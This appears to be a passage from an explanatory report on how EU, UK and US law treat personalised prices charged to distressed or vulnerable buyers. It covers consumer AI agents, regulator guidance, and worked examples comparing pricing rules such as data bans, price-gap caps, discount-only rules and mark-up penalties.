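The DFA also covers AI agents that buy things for consumers. The legal scholar Christoph Busch had warned in a research paper that a reform without specific rules for these agents could leave consumers vulnerable, according to MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025).

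Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers consumers such an agent, including a shop with its own assistant. Scannell (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, explains that on first use the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria such as a price limit, or none. The consumer could change this choice at any time. If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of the consumer's choice.

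If Marta had told an agent to ask before spending more than €130 on a room, it would have had to show her the €180 price before booking. She might then have asked it to look elsewhere, or told it to go ahead because she couldn't face thinking about hotels. An agent working without confirmation could have paid the €180 without asking her. According to the proposal's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), she would keep her consumer rights in either case. But Article 26 regulates the agent's dealings with its user, and Article 13 would still cover the price that a hotel quotes to the agent. Article 26 does not apply to financial services.

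### Penalties and timetable

The DFA would let the Commission investigate and punish certain large cross-border infringements itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. At present it can only coordinate national authorities, as Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) notes. When national authorities impose fines in coordinated cases, the maximum would still be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. CCIA expects overlapping authorities to enforce the rules inconsistently.

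Larger fines do little to make personalised prices easier to detect. Marta can see that she paid €180, but not that the site would have charged her €120 without her browsing history. BEUC wants businesses to have to prove they complied with the law once consumers point to possible misconduct. For a personalised price, that could mean showing which data went into it, information that only the seller has.

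The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions on the proposal and may change it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force, and the UCPD continues to apply until then.

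## How UK law protects vulnerable consumers from personalised prices

When the UK left the EU, it kept the UCPD's rules in the Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) replaced those regulations for anything traders do from 6 April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the main national enforcer, tells traders in its guidance *Unfair commercial practices* (2025) to expect much the same requirements as before. But Parliament changed several of the words that made Marta's case weak under EU law. Suppose she, her hotel and its booking site are all in the UK, her reference price is £120, and the site quotes her £180.

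The DMCC Act bans 32 practices outright, such as fake reviews, but not personalised pricing. It also requires traders to include certain information in any offer. Other practices are unfair only if they involve a misleading action, a misleading omission, an aggressive practice or a lack of professional diligence, and are likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

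### Who counts as vulnerable

The UCPD lists infirmity, age and credulity as grounds for vulnerability. Under section 247 of the DMCC Act, a group may be vulnerable because of its members' age, physical or mental health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in", and the list is not exhaustive. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2024) describes this as an expansion of the old definition, which did not mention circumstances. The CMA gives mourning, divorce and job loss as examples of such circumstances, so Marta would not have to argue that grief is a kind of infirmity.

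The UK wording is also wider than the EU's proposed DFA, under which a misfortune must be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Section 247 has no such condition, so it could cover the passenger on the way to hospital, who is thinking clearly but has no time. It might also cover shoppers with only one store within reach, though the CMA's examples don't go that far.

A group in a difficult situation qualifies only if it is particularly vulnerable to the practice in question, meaning that the practice is especially likely to change its members' decisions. The CMA gives the example of advertising training courses to people who have just been made redundant.

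The trader must also have been able to foresee the group's vulnerability. The CMA stresses that this test is objective, so it doesn't matter whether the trader actually foresaw the vulnerability. A booking site that never checked which customers it charged the most might still meet the test if a reasonable trader would have checked.

The UCPD also uses foreseeability, but its rule covers only practices that are likely to distort the behaviour of a single, clearly identifiable group. Section 247 doesn't require the group to be clearly identifiable or to be the only one affected. This matters for pricing software, which may raise the price for both grieving and careless guests.

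When section 247 applies, the authority considers how the average member of the group would react. The average bereaved traveller is more likely than the average consumer to accept a price of £180 without checking another hotel.

### Whether the site must say the price is personalised

UK law does not expressly require sellers to tell buyers that a price is personalised. The EU's requirement took effect after the UK had left, and the UK did not copy it. Data protection law requires sellers to explain what they use personal data for, but they can do so in a privacy notice that few people read.

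Section 230 of the DMCC Act lists what a trader must include when it invites someone to buy, such as the total price with all unavoidable charges, or the method of calculation if the trader can't work out the price in advance. Marta saw the full £180, so this section didn't require the site to explain anything more. Leaving out a listed item is automatically unfair, with no need to show that it affected anyone's decision. The list also includes any information that other legislation requires in an offer, so if Parliament added the EU's notice to another law, leaving it out could become automatically unfair.

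Without such a law, the CMA would have to rely on section 227, which covers information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. The CMA could argue that buyers need to know a price is personalised because many would then check a rival site. The booking site would answer that buyers need only the price to compare.

The UK government's note for the OECD's *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era* (2018) gives the CMA some support. It says personalisation is more likely to do harm when consumers are unaware of it or can't tell how the seller set the price, because they then have no baseline to judge the price against. But the note, which predates the DMCC Act, also warns that disclosure achieves little if it is confusing or comes too late in the purchase.

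Marta's grief could weaken this argument, because a notice that might send an average shopper to another site might make no difference to someone too upset to look. The CMA would do better to base the argument on the ordinary average consumer. It probably could, since bereaved people are not especially vulnerable to the lack of a notice they would have ignored.

A false statement would be much easier to deal with than silence. If the site had called £180 its lowest price for that room, it would have given false information, which is a misleading action.

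The difference also affects who can bring a claim. The DMCC Act's scheme for private claims covers misleading actions and aggressive practices, but not omissions or a lack of professional diligence. Marta's strongest claim in the EU was that the site had hidden the personalisation. In the UK, she would have to leave that complaint to the CMA or her local trading standards office.

### Pressure and professional diligence

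A practice is aggressive under section 228 if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence. One factor in deciding this is whether the practice exploits any vulnerability of a consumer, including the kinds listed in section 247. Unlike the equivalent factor in the UCPD, this one does not require the trader to be aware of the vulnerability or the consumer's judgement to be impaired. It could therefore count against a site whose model had learned, without anyone noticing, to charge grieving people more.

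But undue influence requires pressure, which a high price alone does not create. Marta's case would be much stronger if the site had also used her browsing history to decide to show her a timer counting down to the offer's expiry.

Professional diligence is the more promising route. Section 229 defines it much as the UCPD does. The law firm BCLP's *Digital Markets Competition and Consumer Act* (2025) explains that the CMA regards this requirement as a safety net for practices that the other prohibitions miss. In the CMA's view, diligence includes considering consumers' legitimate interests and taking steps to protect them. Charging somebody more because she is grieving is hard to reconcile with that duty. The site's best reply is that sellers have always charged what buyers will pay, and that UK law does not entitle every guest to the same price.

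The CMA would also have to show that the lack of diligence was likely to change people's decisions. The DMCC Act drops the UCPD's further requirement that the practice appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The CMA's guidance confirms that a decision can be about the terms of a purchase as well as whether to buy.

Marta could therefore argue that a site taking proper care would have quoted her £120, and that she would have booked at that price, so agreeing to pay £180 was a decision she would not otherwise have made. The site would rightly object that any price increase changes a decision in this sense, but an increase would be unlawful only if it also breached professional diligence, which ordinary increases do not. A court might still find the argument too clever, because it makes the effect on the consumer almost automatic once a breach is proved. If a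 court accepted it, the hospital passenger could use it too, even though he would have taken the taxi at almost any price.

### What the CMA can do and what it has done

Under the old regulations, the CMA had to take a firm to court. It can now decide for itself that a firm has broken consumer law, fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers.

The CMA can open a case if it has reasonable grounds to suspect an unfair practice, according to Mondaq's *CMA investigates businesses over pricing and finalises pricing guidance*. It must then publish a notice that names the firm and gives the reason. The low threshold for opening a case helps with personalised prices, because outsiders can seldom prove how a seller set them. Once a case is open, the CMA can demand the firm's internal records.

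*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026), by the CMA's executive director for consumer protection, reviews the first 18 months of these powers. By 14 October 2026, the CMA had opened 20 investigations. Since April 2026, it had settled seven cases, imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. Three settlements over online pricing, with Gold's Gym, Wayfair and the retailer Buy It Direct, accounted for more than £6 million in fines.

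Cochrane describes no case about personalised prices, but does not say what the investigations into Adobe, Euro Car Parks and Ryanair are about. The pricing cases concern how firms present prices, such as hiding compulsory fees until late in the purchase or preselecting paid extras. Other cases concern fake or misleading reviews, and one concerns what Microsoft told subscribers about new AI features.

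Mishcon de Reya's *CMA consumer protection and greenwashing practical guide for brands* lists aggressive sales practices that prey on people in vulnerable positions as one of the CMA's priorities. But the CMA is also concentrating on the more egregious practices where the law is clear, and it is uncertain how the law applies to Marta's £180.

A very large firm could also face a competition case. The UK's 2018 note to the OECD suggests that a firm might abuse a dominant position by using algorithms to work out the most each consumer will pay. Such a case would not help customers of a booking site with several strong rivals.

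### Who answers for an AI agent

These rules still apply when a seller uses software to set its prices. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) tells firms that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. It says firms should train agents to comply with consumer law, test them before use and monitor them afterwards. They should fix any problems quickly, especially where the agent deals with vulnerable customers.

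*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper the CMA published on the same day, applies the same principle to pricing. Businesses remain responsible for the results of pricing decisions shaped by AI and must take active steps to understand and test their systems. The passage is mainly about the risk that rival firms' agents will learn to keep prices high together, but the principle applies generally. The paper adds that it is likely to be unlawful for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

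This guidance makes it harder for a seller to claim that it could not have foreseen whom its software would exploit. A firm that is expected to test its agent can also be expected to notice if the agent charges distressed people more. But the CMA's examples cover marketing, refunds, customer queries and deal comparison, not agents that set a different price for each buyer.

Regulators have since turned their attention to AI agents that act for consumers. The CMA, the FCA, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers, setting out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market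 (DRCF, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) quotes the regulators' complaint that firms' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers must design agents around customers' interests, explain the risks and let people control how much an agent does without asking. It also said that the terms and conditions should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA, which is still reviewing how Muse works in practice. On 30 November, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for financial firms and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

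If Marta asked Muse to book her room, Meta would be responsible for how Muse served her, and the booking site would still be responsible for the price it quoted. But the DMCC Act's tests depend on how a practice affects a consumer's decision. If Muse chose the room, the site might argue that its price had not exploited anyone's grief, because software, not a grieving person, had accepted it. The CMA could reply that Marta had made the decision by telling Muse to accept whatever it found.

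### The Consumer Duty

Financial firms face stricter rules under the FCA's Consumer Duty, which has applied since July 2023 to products on sale. The duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for their retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also provide fair value, meaning a price that is reasonable in relation to the product's benefits.

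Firms can still charge different groups different prices under the Duty, but they must consider whether each group, including customers who may be vulnerable, gets fair value. The FCA's 2021 guidance defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It lists the same four sources of vulnerability as the FCA's earlier insurance study: poor health, life events such as bereavement, little ability to withstand a shock, and low knowledge or confidence.

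Suppose Marta's mother, newly widowed, renews her home insurance without comparing prices. The ban on price walking still lets her insurer charge her more because it predicts from her data that she won't shop around, provided it treats new customers the same way. The Consumer Duty could close this gap, because the FCA's rulebook includes an example of bad faith in which a firm takes advantage of a customer's vulnerability in a way likely to cause them detriment. This is the closest UK law comes to the cause test, which depends on why a buyer's price is higher.

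The fair value requirement would protect her less because it compares the price with the product's benefits, not with her reference price. An insurer could add £30 because of her bereavement and still sell a policy worth the money.

The FCA also expects firms to understand the needs of vulnerable customers and to monitor whether those customers do worse than others, but Article 13 of the DFA excuses traders from processing extra data to find out who is vulnerable. An insurer that followed the FCA's approach would probably discover that its model charged bereaved customers more. If it then did nothing, it would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

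Customers can't sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The Duty doesn't help Marta with her hotel room, because it covers only firms that the FCA regulates.

### Prices and protected traits

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits almost all providers of goods or services to the public from offering a person worse terms because of their disability, race, sex, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, or pregnancy and maternity. It also protects adults from worse terms because of their age, unless the provider can show that they are a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. In its 2018 note to the OECD, the UK accepted that personalised prices based on a protected characteristic may be illegal.

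Bereavement, debt and urgent need are not protected traits, so the Equality Act would not cover Marta. It would cover some other distressed buyers, such as those with cancer, which counts as a disability from diagnosis. If a site charged a guest with cancer more because his browsing history showed that he was having treatment at a nearby hospital, it would be treating him unfavourably because of something arising from his disability. That would be unlawful if the site knew about the disability, or could reasonably be expected to know, and had no adequate justification, which a wish for more profit is unlikely to provide.

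A seller can also discriminate indirectly without using a protected trait. If a model set prices by neighbourhood and this put customers of one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the seller would have to justify the method. In the UK, Staples' distance-based prices could have required such a justification if the customers living far from a rival shop had been disproportionately from one ethnic group, but not merely because they were poorer.

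Tinder would have had to justify charging British users aged 30 to 49 more than younger ones. But the law lets businesses offer concessions to particular age groups, which is why cinemas can sell pensioners cheaper tickets. Tinder could have argued that its lower price for young people was such a concession. A separate exception lets financial firms use age to assess risk.

### Which distressed buyers have a case

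The table applies the three sets of rules to five buyers. In the first four cases, the seller's software has raised the price because data about the buyer suggest they will pay more.

| Buyer | DMCC Act | Consumer Duty | Equality Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta, booking a hotel room for a funeral | Arguable, for lack of professional diligence | Does not apply | No protected trait |
| Her mother, renewing home insurance | Arguable on the same ground | Strong case, for lack of good faith | Only if the price depends on a protected trait |
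| A passenger taking a taxi to hospital | Arguable on the same ground | Does not apply | Only if the fare depends on a protected trait |
| A guest with cancer, booking near a hospital | Arguable on the same ground | Does not apply | Strong case if the site should have known |
| A patient who pays the same high price as everyone else for an essential medicine | Weak | Does not apply | Weak |

The patient has the weakest case because the seller treats everybody alike and hides nothing. Competition law might help if the seller is dominant, but consumer law mostly does not regulate how high a price is.

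The government has shown some interest in high prices themselves. In July 2026, Hodge (2026) reported in *U.K. set to ramp up consumer protection against price gouging* that the UK was preparing stronger protection. A rule against gouging could help when everyone faces a high price in an emergency. It would help Marta only if it also covered a price raised for a single buyer, and £180 is not an outrageous price for a hotel room.

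New rules will also help people who forget to cancel subscriptions. From January 2027, firms will have to keep subscribers better informed and make it easier for them to leave. This should reduce what a seller can earn from inattentive customers, whether or not it uses personal data to find them.

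## Rules that let a pricing algorithm give discounts but not exploit need

Under EU and UK consumer law, the main question is whether a trader distorted a buyer's decision, so a surcharge alone is hard to challenge. Lawmakers or careful sellers could instead limit the prices that software sets or the data it uses. But it is hard to stop surcharges on people in need without also losing the discounts that let poorer buyers afford a product.

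Suppose a product costs 30 to supply and has ten potential buyers. Four are students who would pay up to 50, and four others would pay up to 80. The other two need it urgently and would pay 140, although they would normally pay only 80. A seller that must charge everyone the same price chooses 80 and makes a profit of 300, and the students go without. A seller that can personalise freely charges 50, 80 and 140 and makes a profit of 500.

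A good rule would lead the seller to charge students 50 and everybody else 80. All ten would buy, the seller would earn 380, and nobody would pay more than their reference price, which is 80 for the two in need. The table shows the most profitable prices under several rules.

| Rule | Students pay | The four others pay | The two in need pay | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | Do not buy | 80 | 80 | 300 | 120 |
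| No rule | 50 | 80 | 140 | 500 | 0 |
| No data on need | 50 | 80 | 80 | 380 | 120 |
| No data on need, but a perfect proxy | 50 | 80 | 140 | 500 | 0 |
| Same spread of prices for people in need and everyone else | Do not buy | 80 | 80 and 140 | 360 | 60 |
| Highest price at most 1.6 times the lowest | Do not buy | 80 | 128 | 396 | 24 |
| Highest price at most 30 above the lowest | 50 | 80 | 80 | 380 | 120 |
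| Discounts only, from a posted price held at 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 380 | 120 |
| Discounts only, from any posted price | 50 | 80 | 140 | 500 | 0 |
| Large enough penalty on mark-ups over the reference price | 50 | 80 | 80 | 380 | 120 |

### Keeping data about need out of the model

The simplest rule bars the seller from using data that reveal need. The seller can still recognise students but cannot tell the other six buyers apart. Charging all six 80 earns a profit of 300, while charging them 140 would earn only 220 because four of them would not buy.

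A rule against using certain data fails if the seller has a proxy, which is permitted data from which its model can infer the forbidden data. A hotel site barred from using searches for funeral directors may still know that a guest booked a room for the same night within two minutes, without looking at a second hotel. A model trained to predict sales will learn any such pattern that helps it do so, even if nobody went looking for it.

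Even an inaccurate proxy can do damage. Suppose it flags three buyers, the two in need and one of the four others. Charging all three 140 earns 220, while charging them 80 earns 150, so the seller charges 140. Its total profit is 450, and the buyer flagged by mistake doesn't buy. The seller gains by charging a group 140 instead of 80 if more than about 45% of the group's members are in need.

A regulator can't solve this by forbidding everything that correlates with need, because that would abolish the student discount. In the example, none of the students is in need but a third of the other buyers are, so whether a buyer has a student card is a weak proxy for need.

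The same problem has arisen with race. Kallus and Zhou, in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, recall that the tutoring company Princeton Review set prices by postcode, which led to higher prices for Asian customers. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, argue that banning the use of protected traits may have little effect when so many other variables can stand in for them.

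They study a rule about results instead. Among buyers who cost the same to serve, the protected group must face the same spread of prices as everyone else. American fair-lending law similarly requires that black and white borrowers with the same expected cost of default get the same interest rates.

Under this rule, the seller must offer the two buyers in need the same mix of prices as the other eight. It profits most by charging 140 to the students and one of the buyers in need, and 80 to everyone else. It could charge the first group 50, but five sales at 50 make a profit of 100, while a single sale at 140 makes 110. The students therefore lose their discount, and one person in need still pays 140. In Strack and Yang's model, the rule similarly prices some low-value buyers out of the market and leaves the highest-value buyers with no surplus.

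They also consider a stricter version, under which the two groups must be equally likely to buy and the buyers in each group must pay the same distribution of prices. The seller then charges 50 to the students and one of the two people in need, and 80 to the rest. It earns 350, and all ten buy. This is much better for people in need, although which of them gets the lower price is arbitrary. In Strack and Yang's model, the stricter version helps the group with high valuations at the expense of the group with low ones. The students lose nothing in this example, but only because they had no surplus to lose.

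### Limiting the gap between prices

A price-gap rule limits how far apart prices can be, whatever the reasons for the difference. A lawmaker who wanted to permit prices of 50 and 80 but not 140 might cap the highest price at 1.6 times the lowest, since 80 is 1.6 times 50.

The seller earns more by dropping the student discount than by complying in the way the lawmaker intended. Its lowest price then becomes 80, so it can charge people in need 128. It makes 396 this way, compared with 380 if it charges 50 and 80. Students lose their discount because of the cap, and people in need still pay most of the surcharge.

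Only a ratio of 2 works in this example. With a lower cap, the seller does best by dropping the students. With a higher cap, it keeps the students but charges the two customers in need more than 100.

A cap of 30 on the difference between prices does work. If the seller charges students 50, it can charge nobody more than 80, and it earns 380. If it stopped selling to students, it could charge people in need 110, but it would earn only 360. The two caps differ because raising the lowest price from 50 to 80 raises the highest allowed price by 48 under the ratio cap but by only 30 under the difference cap.

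In *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compare a cap on the difference between prices with a cap on their ratio, for a monopolist that knows exactly what each buyer would pay. For several common patterns of demand, tightening either cap raises consumer surplus and lowers profit. Total surplus falls because the seller raises its lowest price and stops selling to the buyers who would pay least. For the same profit, the cap on the difference leaves consumers better off than the cap on the ratio.

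But Xu and colleagues think a limit on the ratio is easier to turn into policy, because one number could suit many products. A cap of 30 on the price difference could restrict what a hotel charges for a room, but it would have no effect on the price of a loaf of bread. Their ratio compares prices after subtracting the cost, and limiting it would not help the students here. To permit prices of 50 and 80, the limit would have to let the highest margin be 2.5 times the lowest, and the seller would then stop selling to students and charge people in need the full 140.

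Maxime Cohen, Adam Elmachtoub and Xiao Lei proposed several such limits for a seller that sees only which group a buyer belongs to. One caps the gap between two groups' prices at a fraction of the gap the seller would choose without the limit. In the example, the widest unrestricted gap is 90, so allowing a third of it would give the cap of 30 that works. *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* (2021) builds this limit into software that is still learning how demand responds to price, which suggests that sellers could use it in practice. However, a regulator would have to know what prices the seller would have charged without the limit.

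All price-gap rules have the weakness of treating discounts and surcharges alike. If the students were willing to pay 65 instead of 50, a cap of 30 on the price gap would let the seller charge people in need 95.

### Allowing only discounts

Another rule would let sellers use personal data to lower a price but never to raise it. If the posted price stays at 80, the seller can charge students 50 but can't charge anyone 140.

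If the seller is free to choose the posted price, it can post 140 and give the students a discount of 90 and the four others a discount of 60. It then earns 500, as it would without a rule. Sellers may already do something like this. Consumer Reports' *New Jersey becomes third state to curb personalized pricing* (2026) says that Uber and Lyft regularly advertised discounts from original prices that appeared to be inflated.

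A lawmaker could require the posted price to be one that most customers pay. This would rule out a posted price of 140, which only two of the ten buyers would pay, but allow 80, which six would pay. The lawmaker could also require the seller to publish who qualifies for each discount. A shop can easily announce that students pay 50, but it would be unlikely to announce that people travelling to a funeral pay more than the usual 80.

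Kuang and colleagues reach a discount-only outcome differently. In their model, nobody pays more than the uniform price if buyers can switch segments freely. They note that buyers need a legal right to have their personal data erased before they can switch this way. But a passenger on the way to hospital is unlikely to delete an account first.

### Penalising a mark-up over the reference price

The rules so far restrict the seller from outside. A seller could also change the quantity that its software maximises, by subtracting a penalty whenever a price exceeds the buyer's reference price r:

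maximise [(p − c) − λ × max(0, p − r)] × Pr(buy | p, x)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of mark-up. Discounts carry no penalty, because max(0, p − r) is zero when the price p is at or below r.

For a buyer in need, the software scores 50 by charging 80 and 110 − 60λ by charging 140. If λ is 0.9, the higher price scores 56, so the software charges 140. If λ is 1.1, the higher price scores 44, so the software charges 80. The surcharge stays at 60 until λ reaches 1 and then disappears, rather than shrinking gradually as λ rises.

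The change is more gradual if the software can't predict exactly what a buyer would pay. Suppose it estimates that someone in need is certain to buy at 80, and that the chance of a sale falls in a straight line to zero at 200. Without a penalty it would charge 115. With λ at 0.5 it would charge 90, and at about 0.58 it would charge 80. But a seller can't count on that much uncertainty, and only a λ above 1 is enough however accurate the software's estimates are. Each extra unit of price then adds more in penalty than in revenue, while the chance of a sale can only fall.

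When λ is above 1, the penalty has the same effect as a cap at each buyer's reference price. Unlike a ban on data, the penalty lets the seller use what it knows about buyers' needs to help them, for example with a bereavement discount. It also makes proxies useless for surcharges, because it applies to the price, whatever data produced it. This holds only if the reference price itself is free of proxies.

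The seller gives up 120 in profit, so it needs a reason to choose a high λ, such as a legal duty or fear for its reputation. It must also use software that maximises a score, rather than a sales agent that it instructs in words.

### Estimating the reference price

The UK's insurance rule used the prices that insurers already quoted to new customers as its reference price. Most other sellers would have to estimate a reference price by working out what they would charge without the data that reveal vulnerability.

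One method is to train a second pricing model without those data. Someone first has to list the data to exclude, including likely proxies. For the hotel site, the list might include searches for funeral directors, how quickly the guest booked and whether they looked at other hotels. The second model then predicts sales from the remaining data, such as the dates, the type of room and whether the guest is a student.

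The second model, like any pricing model, needs data from price tests. A higher reference price lets the seller charge more, so a seller that can choose between several plausible models has a reason to prefer the one with the highest estimates. The seller should therefore commit to its method before seeing the results, and an auditor should be able to rerun the model.

Another method is to give a randomly chosen 5% of customers the second model's prices. Comparing what they pay with what everyone else pays shows how much the extra data have raised prices in practice. In the ten-buyer example, customers who are not students would pay an average of 80 in the 5% group and 100 outside it.

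The second model does not protect anyone if need is common. Suppose there are four buyers in need instead of two. Without data on need, the seller earns 400 by charging all eight non-students 80, and 440 by charging them 140. The reference price is then 140, and the four ordinary buyers go without. For a product that people mostly buy in an emergency, a regulator would have to use a different benchmark, such as what the same people would pay on a normal day or what a competitive market would charge.

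### Why a test for harm needs data on vulnerability

The comparison group shows that the extra data raised the average price by 20, but not who paid the increase. The two people charged 140 could be mourners or rich guests who love the hotel. To tell which, an auditor has to find out who was in need.

Kallus and Zhou point out that auditing is hard because a seller observes only whether someone bought, not what the product was worth to them. They therefore propose measures based on prices and purchases alone. Most of these measures compare groups, so the auditor must know which group each person belongs to.

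Even with that knowledge, the comparison can mislead in either direction. In the good outcome, where students pay 50 and non-students pay 80, people in need pay an average of 80 and everyone else pays an average of 65. The student discount accounts for the whole gap, so the auditor should compare people in need only with other non-students, who also pay 80.

However, an auditor can miss a surcharge by comparing only customers who are alike in too many ways. Suppose the hotel's software charges 140 to anyone who books within two minutes. If the auditor compares mourners only with other guests who booked as quickly, both groups pay the same price and the audit misses the surcharge. *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* makes the general point that treating people with the same data alike does not ensure equal average prices across groups. The auditor has to decide which differences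 justify a different price, and being a student is a better justification than being in a hurry.

Detecting small surcharges also takes large samples. Suppose the average surcharge is 5, and prices for otherwise similar guests typically vary by about 20 for other reasons. With 100 people in need in the comparison group and 100 outside it, a gap of 5 could plausibly be due to chance. With 400 in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If one customer in 20 is in need, finding 400 such people for each group means surveying roughly 8,000 customers per group.

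An independent auditor could survey volunteers, match their answers to the prices they saw and report only the averages, so the seller would not need to hold the answers. However, people in the worst distress are probably the least likely to fill in a survey.

### The American bans

Several American states and cities chose a blunter rule in 2026, which prohibits prices based on any personal data but exempts open discounts. In July, the law firm Skadden (2026) counted more than 50 bills on the subject in 26 states. Maryland and Connecticut had already enacted laws.

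New Jersey's governor signed its Fair Price Protection Act on 23 July, according to Tonsager (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The prohibition takes effect on 1 August 2027. Morgan Lewis' *New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act, Prohibiting 'Surveillance' Pricing for Groceries* (2026) explains that it covers only groceries and household goods such as cleaning products and pet food, although the original bill covered goods and services in general. Shops may still charge different prices for three reasons:

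- It costs more to supply some customers than others.
- The shop offers a genuine discount on published terms to everyone in a broad group, such as teachers or veterans.
- The shop offers a genuine discount through a voluntary loyalty programme with uniform, public terms.

In the case of the ten buyers, the act would let a shop charge 80 and offer every student 50, but not charge anyone 140 because of personal data. The shop couldn't avoid the rule by using proxies for need, because the act prohibits using any personal data outside the exemptions, not just data that reveal need.

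A shop might still exploit the exemptions. The New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) requires a shop to measure a discount against a recent, regular price, and it rules out fictitious prices. But a committee deleted "widely" from the requirement that the shop offer the regular price to the public. Consumer Reports wants the law to require the shop to have actually charged the original price for a substantial period.

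Loyalty programmes leave a larger gap because, as Skadden notes, they may base coupons on past purchases. A pharmacy could publish a rule that members who have bought nothing for two months get 20% off. The terms are the same for everyone, but people who need medicine every week would always pay full price. The American privacy group EPIC warned in its *New Jersey Testimony in Support of A4085, the Fair Price Protection Act* that companies could easily exploit both discount exemptions.

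Cities have extended bans beyond groceries. Seattle's ban, the first by an American city, became law in October 2026, according to Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026). On 12 November the New York City Council passed a similar bill by 44 votes to 5. It covers businesses generally, and Kim's *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (2026) reports that it applies both online and in shops. Like New Jersey's act, it exempts genuine, transparent discounts, including those for students and members of loyalty programmes. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote but had not yet signed the bill when EPIC urged him to in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (2026). New York's state legislature passed its own ban in June, which was still awaiting the governor's decision at the end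 of July.

The city could fine a business up to $1,000 for each violation. A fine works much like λ, except that the seller will multiply it by the chance of being caught. If the amounts in the example are dollars, the surcharge is $60, so even the maximum fine outweighs it only if the seller expects the city to catch more than 6% of its surcharges. In New Jersey, where the maximum for a first offence is $10,000, the threshold is 0.6%. New Jersey also lets customers take action themselves, but they would first have to discover that someone else had paid less.

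### The FTC's draft policy

The FTC says that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalised pricing outright. Its draft policy statement, published on 19 August 2026, relies on its existing power to act against deceptive and unfair practices. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) gives 25 September as the deadline for comments. The statement would not bind anyone, and in each case the FTC would still have to prove that the seller had broken an existing law.

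The draft disclosure rule applies where consumers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price. The seller should tell them clearly that the price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. This is considerably more than the EU requires.

Several of the FTC's examples involve need. In one, almost identical to Marta's case, a hotel charges a guest more because data suggest the guest is travelling to a funeral. In others, a ride to a medical facility costs more because the passenger seems to have a life-threatening condition, and a shop raises the price of security cameras for a recent crime victim. In each example, the FTC objects to charging more without adequate disclosure.

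Disclosure alone would not force the seller to lower the price of 140, because the two buyers in need would pay it anyway. But the seller might drop the surcharge out of embarrassment, since few hotels would want to tell a guest that a room costs more because of a funeral.

The FTC's legal test could support a stricter rule. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In its draft, the FTC reasons that buyers can avoid a personalised price if they know about it, for example by going to another seller. But a passenger with a life-threatening condition can't reasonably shop around, however clear the notice. In a footnote, the FTC declines to say whether some personalised prices are unfair even when the seller discloses them fully. Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect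 Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) urges the agency to go beyond disclosure and limit harmful uses of personal data.

### The case for and against a ban

The main advantage of a ban is that the enforcer has to prove little. Article 13 of the EU's proposed DFA would require proof of vulnerability, knowledge and likely harm, but under New Jersey's act an authority has to show only that personal data affected the price and that no exemption applies. Nobody has to estimate a reference price or ask customers about their difficulties.

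A ban also spares buyers from wondering what a seller has inferred about them. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports told Smalley that businesses forced to change their pricing for New York City may change it nationwide.

Business groups warned that New Jersey's bill to ban surveillance pricing could reduce discounts and raise baseline prices (Redmond, 2026, *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback*). Evidence from elsewhere suggests that this concern is justified. Most of ZipRecruiter's prospective customers would have faced higher prices under such a ban, and the UK's ban on price walking reduced discounts for new home insurance customers. Kallus and Zhou's case studies of vaccine subsidies and interest rates on small loans show how personalised prices can widen access to beneficial products.

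In the ten-buyer example, a ban without exemptions would bring back the uniform price of 80, and total surplus would be 80 lower than if students could pay 50. The seller would bear the whole loss, because students who pay 50 get no surplus. Real discounts match students' willingness to pay less precisely, so a ban would leave some students worse off too.

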